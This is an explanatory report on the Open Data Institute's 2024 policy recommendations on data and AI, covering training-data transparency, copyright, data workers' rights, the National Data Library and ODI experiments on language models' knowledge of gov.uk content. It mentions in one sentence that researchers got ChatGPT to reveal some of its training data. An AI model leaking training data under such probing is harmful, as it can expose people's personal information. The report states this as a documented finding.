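# The Open Data Institute's 2024 policy recommendations on data and AI

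## The Open Data Institute and its 2024 documents

The Open Data Institute (ODI) is a non-profit company in London that advises governments and businesses on how to collect, share and use data. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who works on AI, founded it in 2012. In 2024, the year of a British general election, the ODI published a policy manifesto for all parties (March), a white paper for the new Labour government (July) and a revised list of recommendations (September). In all three, it made much the same argument, that AI systems learn from data, so a government that wants useful and trustworthy AI should start with the quality of the data, who can use it, who has rights in it, and what AI developers disclose about it.

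Public debate at the time centred on the AI models themselves. In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. The Open Data Institute (ODI) began its "data-centric AI" programme the same month. AI engineers already used that term to urge more attention to the data they fed into models. The ODI widened it to include the tools, standards, working practices and communities around the data. Introducing its white paper in July 2024, the ODI said that the existential risks of AI had "yet to materialise" and urged the government to look past the hype.

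### Who pays for the ODI

The ODI told Parliament in its submission *Data Protection and Digital Information (no. 2) bill* (2023) that it has a "mixed funding model". Companies, philanthropic organisations, governments and intergovernmental bodies have all funded its work since 2012. It sells consultancy and training and has a membership scheme.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) has less money to spend on research of its own choosing. Its *Impact Dashboard 2024* (2024) reports £80,000 of this core funding, from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, against a target of £500,000, and revenue of £1.871 million against a target of £5.6 million. The dashboard gives no cut-off date, so these may be part-year figures.

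The McGovern Foundation also supports the data-centric AI programme. The Open Data Institute names two other backers, Omidyar and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy. DSIT has therefore supported the programme that produced a white paper making recommendations to the government on AI.

### Some terms

The ODI places data on a spectrum from open to closed. Anyone may use and republish open data, such as a bus timetable. Shared data is available only to certain people or under certain conditions, as when a health service lets approved researchers study patient records. Closed data stays inside the organisation that holds it. The ODI wants public bodies to publish data by default and to give reasons when they do not, but it does not want all data to be open.

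A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Developers usually train it first on an enormous body of material, much of it from the web, and later "fine-tune" it on a smaller, more selective set. "Training data" refers to both. In its article on transparency, the Open Data Institute observed that most British firms working with AI probably fine-tune existing models rather than train their own.

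### March 2024: the manifesto and the government's plans

The ODI launched its manifesto in Parliament on 20 March 2024. Computer Weekly's *Open Data Institute launches digital policy manifesto* (2024) dates the launch a day later, but the Open Data Institute (2024) gave the date as "Wednesday, 20 March", and the 20th was a Wednesday. Guests received a summary, the Open Data Institute's *Policy Manifesto* (2024). The full text, the Open Data Institute's *ODI Policy Manifesto* (2024), followed on the ODI's website. The ODI addressed both versions to all political parties, hoping they would copy the ideas into their own election programmes. Forty-seven people had contributed at preparatory events, which included online workshops for ODI members.

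The ODI grouped its requests under six principles from its 2023 strategy. The principles concern data infrastructure, open data, trust, independent organisations, inclusion, and skills. Data infrastructure means datasets, identifiers and registers, together with the standards, technology, guidance and organisations that make them usable.

Much of the ODI manifesto was a response to plans of the Conservative government then in office. In a 2023 white paper on AI regulation, ministers had proposed that existing regulators should each apply five principles in their own fields:

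- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The principles had no statutory force. The ODI broadly supported the approach but wanted a legal basis for the regulators' powers and a sixth principle, on data.

It was much harsher about the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before the House of Lords, which it called a "missed opportunity". The bill would have changed British data protection law in several ways:

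- Organisations would largely have lost the duty to appoint a data protection officer and to carry out impact assessments, which are written checks of the risks to people before a project uses their data.
- They would have had to keep records of their data processing only where the data was "high risk".
- The rules on human oversight of significant automated decisions would have become looser, leaving it to the person affected to complain.
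- Ministers would have gained power to set priorities for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which also polices the government's own use of data.
- The Department for Work and Pensions would have gained access to data from benefit claimants' bank accounts.
- Ministers could have switched off direct marketing rules on the use of voters' personal data before an election.

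The ODI objected to the bill on practical grounds as well as over rights. Resham Kotecha, its global head of policy, told Computer Weekly that people who trust the system less will be less willing to share their data. On that view, the bill would have reduced the supply of data needed for the innovation it was meant to encourage.

### From the election to September

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called the election on 22 May. Parliament closed two days later with the data bill unfinished, and the bill fell. So did a private member's bill in the Lords that would have obliged AI developers to report on their training data to a new "AI Authority". Requests to amend the data bill, which appeared under three of the ODI manifesto's six principles, were now obsolete.

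The ODI then wrote five articles with recommendations for the "incoming UK Government", whichever party formed it. They covered transparency about training data, intellectual property, people's rights in the data supply chain, access to data, and public participation. The data supply chain is the people and steps that produce training data, from scraping web pages to labelling images. The article on transparency came out before polling day, and the one on access to data came out after Labour had published its manifesto in June.

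Much of the later discussion concerned a pledge in Labour's manifesto. According to *UK General Election 2024 Party Manifesto Comparison* (2024), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Labour promised on page 35 to create a National Data Library to "bring together existing research programmes and help ...". The summary lists no comparable pledge from the Conservatives or the Liberal Democrats, and it lists Labour's promise to support the AI sector separately, as a matter of industrial strategy. The Open Data Institute's article on access to data combined the two promises, describing the library as a plan to centralise research programmes and support the AI industry. This went further than the pledge, which covered research and public services, and the idea that the library should also serve AI developers came from elsewhere.

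Labour won the election on 4 July. Later that month the ODI published its white paper, "Building a better future with data and AI"; MadTech's *Fundamental issues* (2024) ran the announcement on 25 July. The white paper developed from the five articles. The Open Data Institute's *A year of doing the data work in AI* confirms that the ODI built it around the same five "policy interventions", and the five actions it asked of the new government match the articles one for one, in a different order. The ODI's case now included the National Data Library. FutureScot reported the ODI's position that the government must first make the data "AI-ready", meaning accessible, documented, quality-checked and published to agreed standards.

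In September the ODI revised its March manifesto "to align with the new government's priorities". It kept the six principles and added two requests from the white paper under them, for transparency about the data behind high-risk AI models and for new intellectual property rules. The published summary omits labour rights in the data supply chain, one of the white paper's five actions. The revision presented the National Data Library, which was absent in March, as "a cornerstone of the UK's data infrastructure". The ODI had attacked the Conservatives' data bill, but it now asked Labour to pass the successor, the Digital Information and Smart Data Bill.

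The September list therefore combines the manifesto with parts of the white paper, rewritten for the Labour government. Lobbyists routinely fit their requests to the government in power, and there is nothing improper in that. But it does mean that the ODI took up the National Data Library after Labour had proposed it, rather than Labour adopting the idea from the ODI.

### How politicians and the press responded

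Five senior MPs from three parties spoke at the March launch, and the Open Data Institute (2024) wrote afterwards that it was "delighted to receive cross-party support". It repeated the claim of cross-party support in the article on transparency and in the publicity for its webinar on the new government's first year.

Daisy Cooper, deputy leader of the Liberal Democrats, called the ODI's manifesto "absolutely spot on". Damian Collins, a Conservative former technology minister, thought it "an excellent piece of work", and Labour's Harriet Harman said she strongly supported the ODI's guiding principles. Both front-bench speakers, Julia Lopez for the government and Chris Bryant for Labour, backed smart data schemes, which let customers have their data passed securely to a third party, as Open Banking does.

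There was no such agreement on the data bill, the most contentious item in the manifesto. Lopez, the minister responsible for data, defended the bill in her speech. Bryant said that "lots" of it was "great", but he objected to several parts and described the power to look into claimants' bank accounts as a "fishing expedition". Cooper wanted a digital bill of rights, which appeared in her party's election manifesto but which the ODI had not asked for. The event showed cross-party goodwill, but "support" would be too strong a word, because nobody in the ODI's account promised that their party would adopt a particular recommendation. Bryant came closest when he said that a Labour government would emphasise the role of civil society.

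The ODI's own record of its policy influence in 2024 is also modest. It aimed for three citations in speeches and one further mention, and it recorded two press stories about the manifesto, in Computer Weekly and The Standard.

The Computer Weekly story included original reporting, with an interview and quotations from the launch, though it quoted nobody from outside the ODI and the panel of MPs. Coverage of the July white paper was thinner. MadTech, FutureScot and Startups Magazine's *Fundamental issues like a shortage of high-quality data threaten the AI boom* reproduced the press release largely unchanged. Research Live's *Reforms needed for UK to benefit from AI, says ODI* paraphrased it. Workplace Insight's *Shortage of high-quality data threatens the AI ‘boom’* kept a little distance by writing that the paper "claims to identify" weaknesses, but did not test the claim.

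Only Artificial Lawyer's *ODI Targets GenAI's Lack of Data Transparency* (2024) offered a view of its own. The legal technology site found the goals "sensible and important" but thought they had come late, because AI companies had already trained their models on other people's work and many thousands of people were already using the results. It also noted that the ODI said little about the accuracy of AI systems' outputs, as opposed to the quality of their inputs. This criticism is reasonable, since good training data does not guarantee correct answers. The site wrongly guessed that "fair labour practices" meant the treatment of authors whose work AI companies had taken. The phrase refers to the workers who help to produce training data. None of this coverage is an independent assessment of the ODI's research, and the number of articles about the white paper should not count as evidence for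 it.

### The ODI's own interests

The ODI stood to gain from several of its recommendations, most plainly from the manifesto's request for public funds for independent organisations that work on data and AI. The ODI was open about its interest, warning that "organisations like ours" were losing government support. It cited as a model a US initiative of November 2023 worth more than $200 million. The short version of the manifesto describes this as a US government fund, but the full text refers to an initiative "with philanthropic organisations", which is a weaker precedent for spending taxpayers' money.

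The ODI also sells some of what it recommends. It urged the government to invest in data assurance, which means checking and certifying that data and an organisation's handling of it can be trusted. In the same year, it was developing its own data assurance services. On the Digital Marketplace, a government procurement site, it offers help with data infrastructure and data literacy, both themes of the manifesto. Kotecha sat on the government's Smart Data Council while the ODI was calling for more smart data schemes, and the ODI was helping to deliver a government-backed prize in the same field.

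Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing machine learning datasets. The ODI co-chairs the working group that develops it at MLCommons, an industry consortium, and has called government support for it "vital". The ODI disclosed this role in the same sentence as the recommendation. Because anyone may use the format, the ODI gains influence more than income from its spread.

Solid, a more awkward case, is an open standard for keeping personal data in online stores called pods, so that each person decides which apps and organisations may see which data. Berners-Lee developed it with his laboratory at MIT, and in 2017 he co-founded a company, Inrupt, to support its commercial use. The ODI praised Solid's "great potential" in July 2024, before it ran the project. It took over on 17 October, when Berners-Lee (2024) told Solid's volunteers that the ODI would now organise their community.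 Inrupt (2024) still listed him as its chief technology officer. Shadbolt is also linked to Solid. He leads EWADA, an Oxford research group that contributed to the September recommendations, and EWADA's *Design issues in the new year* places Solid at the core of the group's technical work.

In February 2025 the Open Data Institute sent evidence to the MPs examining Labour's data bill, by then renamed the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It recommended that they explore Solid as a possible "robust technical foundation" for the legislation. The submission has a paragraph about the ODI and a section about Solid, but the ODI did not mention in either that it had been running the project for four months.

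## What the ODI asked for and why

An AI model picks up the gaps and prejudices in its training data. In the Open Data Institute's words, "models are as good as the datasets". Between the manifesto and the white paper, the ODI added a second worry, that AI developers relied on "a handful of machine learning datasets" with weak governance, meaning poor arrangements for deciding how people collect, share and use the data. When many developers use the same few sources, one bad dataset can affect many products, including some in healthcare, finance and public services.

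The ODI expected several harms to follow. Models would treat some groups unfairly. Developers would break data protection or copyright law, and outsiders would struggle to find out. The firms that already held the most data would gain an even greater advantage. People who felt exploited would stop sharing their data, which would make good data even scarcer for developers.

Companies may not fix this themselves, because good data is expensive. In *Data-centric AI*, an introduction to its research programme, the Open Data Institute (ODI) warned that developers might cut costs by using lower-quality data or synthetic data, which software generates to stand in for real records. The models would then get worse over time. The ODI therefore wanted government to require better practices across the industry.

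That is a reasonable argument for intervention. The ODI also warned, more dramatically, of a "dot com moment" for AI and, on its web page for the white paper, of "model and business collapse". It gave no date or probability. Like the existential risks that the ODI played down, the collapse had not yet materialised. The case for reform is stronger without this forecast, since the harms to particular people and firms are much better documented.

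The white paper turned the argument into five actions, one for each of the earlier articles.

### Access to data

The first action was to give a wide range of developers access to well-governed data from public and private bodies. Developers had built foundation models largely from material that anyone could collect, such as Wikipedia, online forums and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. But some of these sources were closing. The Open Data Institute reported that nearly 14% of the most popular websites blocked Common Crawl's bot, often to protect their copyright and perhaps to sell access privately to AI companies. Good datasets were also becoming more expensive, because their quality depends on expert human work.

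The ODI feared a "data winter", in which open sources close and only those who can pay have access. Large companies would cope because they have stockpiles of data and, unlike start-ups and universities, can afford to buy licences or fight in court. A publisher that blocks AI crawlers to defend itself against big technology companies may therefore help those companies against their smaller rivals. The loss of open sources would also hurt other researchers, who use Common Crawl and Wikipedia to study subjects such as web censorship and the history of science, and often have no substitute.

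Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance and co-founder of The GovLab, has made the fullest version of this argument in *The Emergence of a Data Winter*. He lists eight causes, including government cuts to open data, growing caution within institutions, and data hoarding in response to generative AI. If he is right, rules for AI developers alone would not restore access to the data. In *AI Summer, Data Winter* (2026), he wrote that access to AI-ready data may determine whether the "AI summer" can last.

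The 14% figure is weaker evidence than the phrase "data winter" suggests. About 86% of the most popular sites did not block the bot, although those that did may have been among the most valuable for training. The figure also covers only one crawler at one point in time, so it cannot show how fast access was shrinking.

The ODI wanted the government to follow the "FAIR" principles for public data, making it findable, accessible, interoperable (so that different systems can combine it) and reusable. It also wanted steady funding for organisations that build, check and look after large datasets. It gave the example of INSIGHT, a collection of more than 25 million retinal images that researchers use to develop AI for diagnosing degenerative disease.

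The ODI was vaguer about data held by companies. In the article, it asked the government to "explore" ways of opening up such data, building on smart data schemes, and to support research into licensing. It had been bolder in its March manifesto, saying the government "must" mandate fair access for AI uses with large social effects, such as work on misinformation, climate and infectious diseases. It did not explain which companies would have to open their data, or whether they could charge for it.

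### Rights in the data supply chain

The second action was to enforce data protection and labour rights for the people behind training data. The ODI dealt with privacy and employment together because it believed the rush to build foundation models was making existing legal protections in both areas harder to enforce.

Data workers label images, filter out harmful material and correct the text that models produce. The market for this work was worth $2 billion in 2022 and could reach $17 billion by 2030, according to figures cited by the Open Data Institute. Most of the workers live in low- and middle-income countries. A Time magazine investigation in 2023 found that AI workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour and worked as independent contractors without health insurance, pensions or paid leave. One experienced worker described viewing graphic suicide content without warning or counselling.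 Other investigators found children labelling data.

A British organisation that buys a finished model may know nothing about this, because developers rarely disclose who worked on the data. The same secrecy hides personal information that developers have scraped from the web. Twelve national data protection authorities, including Britain's, had jointly stated that mass scraping of personal information can count as a reportable data breach in many countries. Researchers had also got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data.

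The ODI made three recommendations here:

- Any new data law should keep the Information Commissioner independent, preserve existing safeguards and protect subject access requests, with which people obtain the data that an organisation holds about them.
- The government should enforce existing rules in Britain's own data-labelling industry, make labour rights and data protection central to its AI safety work, and press for better conditions abroad.
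- It should fund organisations that set ethical standards for data work, and help British firms to meet them.

The evidence of harm is strong, but the proposed remedies are weak where they matter most. Britain can inspect a labelling company in London but not one in Nairobi, so for overseas companies the ODI proposed only that the government cooperate internationally and "use its influence". The ODI did not ask for a duty on British buyers to check their suppliers' working conditions, which would have given ministers more leverage. It described a new EU directive that presumes platform workers to be employees, but did not recommend that Britain copy it. In the press release for the white paper, carried by MadTech, the ODI said that labour rights legislation would be "vital" to AI safety, but did not say what Parliament should put in it.

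### More say for the public

The third action would give people more say over how others share and use data for AI. The usual method is consent, which the ODI thought was failing. People face so many requests that they stop reading them, and they rarely know what they are agreeing to. Even a well-informed choice to opt in or out gives them no influence over how a company designs or uses its system.

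Online communities had already pushed back when companies ignored them. Reddit users shut down forums in protest at the sale of their conversations to AI firms. DeviantArt, a website for artists, planned to let developers train on its users' work by default, but had to back down. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, blocked contributors who deleted their own answers in protest at its deal with OpenAI. The Open Data Institute saw these disputes as a warning to developers too, because contributors who leave stop producing data for future training.

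The ODI asked first for stronger individual controls. It wanted these to cover the prompts people type into chatbots and the feedback they give, because both can reveal what a person is working on or planning. It pointed to banking as a precedent.

The ODI also wanted the public to help set the terms for using sensitive data and "critical national data assets". It said the government could start with public dialogues and then consider citizens' assemblies with decision-making power. In one experiment the ODI cited, the AI company Anthropic and its partners used the opinions of 1,000 Americans to write principles for a model. The resulting model was slightly less biased than the standard version and equally capable. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the participants had power, because Anthropic decided what to do with the result.

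Collective bodies could give people more bargaining power. In a data cooperative, for instance, members decide together who may use their data. During the debates on the Conservatives' data bill, some parliamentarians had proposed "data communities". People could assign their data rights to these communities, which could then negotiate with AI developers. The ODI wrote approvingly of such bodies, but its closing recommendations did not include a legal framework for them. It asked more generally for consistent funding of participation projects and research into which methods work. It acknowledged that governments had little experience with participation, and that most existing exercises consulted people without sharing power.

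### Copyright

The fourth action was to update intellectual property law. A text and data mining exception in copyright law lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. In 2024 the British exception, which dated from 2014, covered only non-commercial research. AI companies argued that they could not negotiate licences for billions of items. Many creators thought this did not justify unlicensed use, and more than 8,000 authors had signed a letter complaining that AI companies had used their books without paying.

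The Open Data Institute warned that if people earn nothing from writing or research, they will produce less of it, and future models will have less to learn from. But it also warned that if developers can train only on expensive licensed material, large AI companies and large rights holders will do well while small developers drop out. It quoted Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who doubted that studios would pass the licensing money on to artists. The institute doubted that opt-outs would solve the problem, because each artist has to withdraw works one by one.

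The ODI first proposed avoiding one rule for all works. The law might treat a pop song and an important scientific paper differently, because leaving the song out of a training dataset is a small loss, while leaving out the paper could hold back medical research. Its second proposal was collective bargaining. Britain already has collective management organisations, which license works and collect royalties for many creators, and the government could have them negotiate with AI developers. Finally, the ODI said Britain should align its rules with those of other countries, above all by agreeing a standard way for publishers to signal whether developers may train on their works.

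Collective bargaining is the best of these ideas because it answers both complaints. A single illustrator has no bargaining power against an AI company, and the company cannot negotiate with a million illustrators separately. But collective bargaining works only if developers need permission to copy works. Otherwise, the collective organisation has little to sell. The ODI asked only that the government "clarify the scope" of its copyright exceptions. It took no position on whether commercial developers should need permission, which was the main point in dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

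The copyright proposals are also in tension with the first action, because any tool that makes it easier for publishers to refuse will close some of the sources that the ODI wanted to keep open. The ODI acknowledged this risk but did not decide which goal should take priority. It cited a warning from Creative Commons, the organisation behind widely used open licences, that heavy use of such signals could be a "net loss for the commons".

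### Disclosure of training data

The fifth action was to increase transparency about the data behind high-risk AI models. Useful disclosure would cover the size and sources of a dataset, who created it and how, what the developer filtered out, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, for example, should know whether the data included patients like its own, and a regulator cannot easily enforce data protection law on a dataset it knows nothing about.

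Developers were disclosing very little. OpenAI had declined to say how it built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Open Data Institute examined 54 AI systems involved in publicly recorded incidents and found identifiable information about the underlying models and data for only a minority. Each item it looked for, such as the sources of the data, was available for fewer than 40% of the systems it could score. Almost none of these systems came with information about copyright, licences or personal data. Systems that have caused public concern may be worse documented than average, but Stanford researchers who looked at ten leading foundation models in 2023 also found that developers were particularly secretive about data.

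The Open Data Institute wanted the government to promote existing documentation tools, including Croissant, and to use them for its own data. It also wanted mandatory reports in a standard form, so that regulators could compare models, and suggested that the government's AI safety body design these reports. It had earlier compared this to financial reporting, where companies cannot decide for themselves what to count.

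The reports would have to cover both main stages of training, pre-training and then fine-tuning. Companies that disclosed anything tended to describe only the fine-tuning data, but harmful or copyrighted material is more likely to be in the vast collections used for pre-training. The ODI also wanted information about data that models use after training, such as documents a chatbot looks up while answering a question.

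This was the most developed of the five proposals. In the article, the ODI had discussed mandatory reporting for foundation models in general, but in the white paper it narrowed the proposal to "high-risk" models. Neither the press release nor the September list defines that term. The definition matters a great deal because a general-purpose model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

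The ODI called transparency a "prerequisite" for regulation and other interventions, but said it was no "silver bullet". At an event about the white paper in October 2024, participants told the ODI that statistics about a dataset were of limited use unless developers also explained why they had included some data and left out the rest. Some also worried about the cost of using Croissant on a large scale.

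### Requests found only in the manifesto

The manifesto ranged more widely than the white paper, and some of its requests were specific enough for a minister to put into law.

The ODI proposed a sixth principle for AI regulation, on data. Resham Kotecha of the ODI told Computer Weekly that it would make everyone think about the datasets underneath AI. The proposal was less useful than it sounds, because the principle was to express the importance of a high-quality, open "data ecosystem", and no single company can comply with that. A regulator can, by contrast, ask whether a particular system is safe or fair.

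Statutory powers for regulators would have made more difference. The ODI wanted regulators to be able to demand information and enforce their decisions. In its 2023 consultation response, summarised in *AI regulation*, the ODI had made its support for the government's approach conditional on adequate funding and training for regulators. The government later announced £10 million to prepare them for AI, as the ODI noted. The manifesto does not estimate what regulators would need.

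Several requests concerned data rights and public accountability:

- **Impact assessments.** Organisations should keep writing them and make them available, so that others can spot risks early. The ODI was inconsistent about the details. One passage of the manifesto would let organisations choose between publishing an assessment and sending it to the regulator, while another calls for open publication in "higher-risk situations".
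- **Public sector algorithms.** The law should require public bodies to report on the algorithms they use and give people a way to challenge the results. The ODI cited the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of sub-postmasters, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued unlawful debt demands to benefit claimants.
- **Collective complaints.** Article 80(2) of the GDPR, the data protection regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU, allows for non-profit groups to complain without instructions from a particular victim. Britain had not put this option into effect. It would help where a practice harms many people slightly, or where the victims do not know about it.
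- **The information regulator.** The Information Commissioner's Office should answer to Parliament instead of the government it polices.
- **Freedom of information.** The Freedom of Information Act should cover companies that provide public services.

The ODI also named one dataset to open, the Postcode Address File, which lists the addresses Royal Mail delivers to. The government sold the file along with Royal Mail in 2013, and a committee of MPs called the sale a mistake. The ODI cited a 2012 estimate that the file was worth between £992 million and £1.32 billion a year to the British economy. That estimate includes the file's value to customers who already pay for it, so the extra benefit of making it free would be smaller. The ODI did not estimate that extra benefit or say what the government might have to pay Royal Mail.

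The ODI asked for a strategy, with a realistic timetable, for expanding smart data schemes. Open Banking had shown that such schemes could work, and the government had named seven sectors for expansion. The ODI also wanted a law requiring social media platforms to give researchers access to data about online harms. The Online Safety Act had not required this, but the EU had already legislated for such access in article 40 of its Digital Services Act.

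The requests on data assurance and data literacy were more general. The ODI predicted that the data assurance market would be worth $5.6 billion within five years, but this forecast estimates customer spending, not whether the checks would make data more reliable. On literacy, the ODI cited a survey in which 76% of business decision-makers lacked confidence in their data skills. It wanted training for leaders, civil servants and the wider public, especially groups at risk of exclusion, but set no target for any of them.

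### Costs and priorities

The manifesto gives no costs for its requests, and the ODI did not rank them. The short version, the Open Data Institute's *ODI Manifesto launch Executive Summary* (2024), lists opening the postcode file and "meaningful participation" in the same kind of table, although a minister could complete the first and could only ever make progress on the second. The white paper numbers its five actions, but their order differs from that of the articles and is a poor guide to priority.

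Some of the proposals would cost the government little, such as changing who appoints and oversees a regulator, which mainly requires legislation. Others, including maintaining datasets, public participation and minimum data standards for local councils, would need money every year. Kotecha accepted that standards cost money, but told Computer Weekly that repairing systems afterwards costs more. This is plausible, though she gave no figures.

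The September revision, *The ODI's updated policy recommendations*, added proposals for a network of regional data hubs and a national strategy for public understanding of data and AI, again without giving costs. The ODI later held ministers to a stricter standard when, in evidence to a parliamentary committee on the government's digital plans, it complained of "vague funding reform proposals" and asked for specific ones before the next spending decisions.

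## Whether public data is ready for AI, and what a National Data Library should do

Labour's manifesto described the National Data Library in one sentence, and for nearly two years after the election few people could say what it would be. The ODI wanted public bodies to make their data AI-ready first and to connect it through open standards. *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025), a joint report by the Tony Blair Institute and the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, proposed something much larger, a national service with its own Act of Parliament that would link records from across government. The library that opened in June 2026 was smaller than either proposal. It was a redesigned data.gov.uk, the catalogue of open public data that the government had run since 2010.

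### Several libraries under one name

The idea of a National Data Library is usually credited to Onward, a centre-right think tank. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), Onward called for a "British Library for Data", a secure central platform where scientists and start-ups could find data for new AI models. Others then used the name for their own plans. Emma Gordon, director of ADR UK, a programme that opens government records to researchers, wanted quicker access to existing data. Gavin Freeguard, an adviser to the ODI, thought the library should coordinate the many bodies that already look after data.

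Tennison (2025), in *What is a fair exchange for access to public data?*, written for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, identified three purposes for a National Data Library in the government's statements: running public services, supporting research and policymaking, and supplying training data to AI developers. Jeni Tennison is a former chief executive of the ODI, but her point does not depend on agreeing with the ODI. A social worker needs the current record of one child, a researcher needs thousands of linked records without names, and an AI developer may want text in bulk. A library that serves one of these users well could therefore be useless to the other two.

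The ODI's own design covered a good deal of this ground. In its advice on the government's AI plan, the Open Data Institute suggested starting with three kinds of data:

- high-quality public data;
- trusted research environments, the secure systems in which approved researchers analyse sensitive records without taking copies away;
- cultural heritage data.

The library would be federated, meaning that each organisation keeps its own data and common standards let users find and combine it. In *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science*, its entry to a competition for technical designs, the ODI also called for shared vocabularies, automated tools for analysis, continuous checks for gaps in the data, and a design the government could afford.

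### The case for a bigger service

The Tony Blair Institute thought the library should concentrate on administrative data, such as tax, welfare, school and health records, because only the government can open these up. For example, linking NHS records to those of the Department for Work and Pensions could help officials design return-to-work programmes for people with particular illnesses.

The plan had three phases. In the first six months, the government would speed up approvals and place "National Data Librarians" in departments to improve data and help people use it. Over the next two and a half years, it would prepare linked datasets, issue reader passes to trusted users, charge companies tiered fees and establish the library in law as an independent body. By year five, the library would handle identifiable personal data under strict safeguards, and each person would have the same identifying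 number across government systems.

The institute estimated that ten early projects would cost up to £200 million and return more than £1 billion, based on the five-to-one return that ADR UK had reported on its own work. Its larger figure, £13 billion a year, is another programme's estimate of what better access to data could be worth to society by 2050. Neither figure is a forecast for this library, and a ratio from established research projects may not hold for a new service many times their size.

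The Open Data Institute replied within days. It liked the phased approach and the help for organisations that hold data, and it agreed that the data should stay where it was. But it had four objections:

- A universal personal identifier would create a central point of weakness and concentrate power. The ODI preferred to join records in ways suited to each purpose, and cited Solid, the personal data standard it had recently taken over.
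- Fees could shut out smaller users, although the ODI accepted that there was a case for industry to pay something.
- The plan treated interoperability mainly as a technical problem, when laws, organisations and the meaning of terms also have to match.
- Six months was too short for the first phase. The ODI had suggested twelve.

The ODI also quoted, with approval, a proposal for a permanent board with members from civil society "such as the Open Data Institute".

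Tennison suggested ways to avoid the argument over fees, which are hard to set and which start-ups may not be able to pay. The government could instead take royalties or shares in companies, or require companies that clean up public data to hand back the corrected version. This last idea suits the ODI's aims particularly well because commercial users would help to repair the data.

The two organisations were closer than their language suggests. In practice, they differed mainly on how long to prepare before linking people's records. Rushing to link bad records produces bad results, but a programme to repair all public data, with no particular user in mind, might never finish. Advice published by the UK government sensibly combined the two positions, recommending starting with small uses and warning against underestimating the work of repairing the key datasets.

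### What AI models knew in 2024

The ODI had evidence for its claim that public data was not ready for AI. In *Methods to assess the UK government's current role as a data provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) ran two experiments at the ODI to test whether AI models had learned from government sources.

The first tested how much worse models would be without government web pages. Retraining a model without them would have cost too much, so Majithia and Simperl made trained models "forget" 20 pages about welfare, including 11 on Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and four on Child Benefit.

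The method reverses ordinary training. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts a text, and training normally lowers it. Over 1,000 small steps, the researchers raised the loss on the government pages while holding it roughly level on a "safe" text, a Wikipedia article about English constitutional law. If θₜ is the model after step t, then at each step they aimed for:

loss(θₜ₊₁, government pages) > loss(θₜ, government pages)

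loss(θₜ₊₁, safe text) ≈ loss(θₜ, safe text)

They used five small models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, two of Google's Gemma with 2 billion, and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion. Each model answered 18 questions about British welfare and one control question about welfare in the United States, before and after the forgetting. Majithia marked all 190 answers himself, counting facts that were wrong, missing or invented.

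These knowledge errors rose by an average of 42.6%, so a model with the average increase would go from 50 errors to about 71. The models' grammar and formatting declined only slightly, and their answers to the American question did not get worse.

In one question, an imaginary single parent in England with two children under 16, a new part-time job and a low income asked whether they could claim Child Benefit and how it would affect other benefits. Before the forgetting, one of the Llama models replied that Child Benefit counts as household income when officials calculate Universal Credit, which Majithia marked as correct. Afterwards, the model suggested that certain income-based benefits would affect Child Benefit. Majithia marked this as an error because Child Benefit is paid at a flat rate.

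The first answer also looks wrong. The Universal Credit rules do not treat Child Benefit as income, although it does count towards the cap on a household's total benefits. If the paper's worked example contains a marking error, a second person should have marked the other 189 answers.

A deeper problem with the method is that forcing a model to forget a page about Child Benefit may also damage what it learned about Child Benefit from newspapers and charities. A question about American welfare would not reveal this, so a British benefit outside the 20 pages would have made a better control. Majithia and Simperl found that the damage was smaller on questions whose answers appeared on many non-government websites, which suggests that the models could still draw on those sources. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that government pages matter most on obscure points, such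 as how two benefits interact. The Open Data Institute went further in public when it described the method as removing gov.uk websites from the models' training data.

The second experiment tested whether models could recall statistics from data.gov.uk. Majithia and Simperl chose five datasets, on smoke alarms, police stop and search, rail injuries, deaths from air pollution and farm prices. They gave the models the start of a sentence, such as one about the stop and search rate for Black people in 2020/21, and checked whether the models completed it with the right number (52.6 per 1,000). They varied the wording and included up to five earlier figures as hints, running 13 tests per dataset on each of three model families, or 195 in all. The models gave the right number in five tests (2.6%).

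Majithia and Simperl concluded that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI". Their test does not establish this, because the Gemma and Qwen models also failed to recall the Bank of England's interest rate and the size of the British population, which are widely published online. Small models are poor at memorising numbers, whatever their source. The Open Data Institute itself found that Common Crawl had collected 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk by April 2024, though those pages may have described datasets without including the figures, which are often in separate files.

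### Newer models and web search

The ODI returned to the subject with a much larger test. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used an AI model to write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 gov.uk pages, and tried out about a third of them on newer systems. A second AI model broke each reply into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines precision (P), the share of the claims that the expected answer supports, with recall (R), the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1:

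score = 2PR / (P + R)

If the expected answer has ten facts and a model makes twelve claims, nine of them supported, then P is 0.75, R is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82.

The 11 models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 when given no example answers. Their scores varied widely from question to question, and none declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions. A member of the public could therefore get several good answers and then, without warning, a bad one.

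These scores are not comparable with the 2024 error counts, and they may be too high. The best performer, Claude 4.5 Haiku, made on average about 17 more claims than the expected answers contained. Most of those extra claims should have lowered its score, so the small Llama model used to check the answers was probably too lenient. The same Llama model was also tested, and it scored higher than ChatGPT 5.2.

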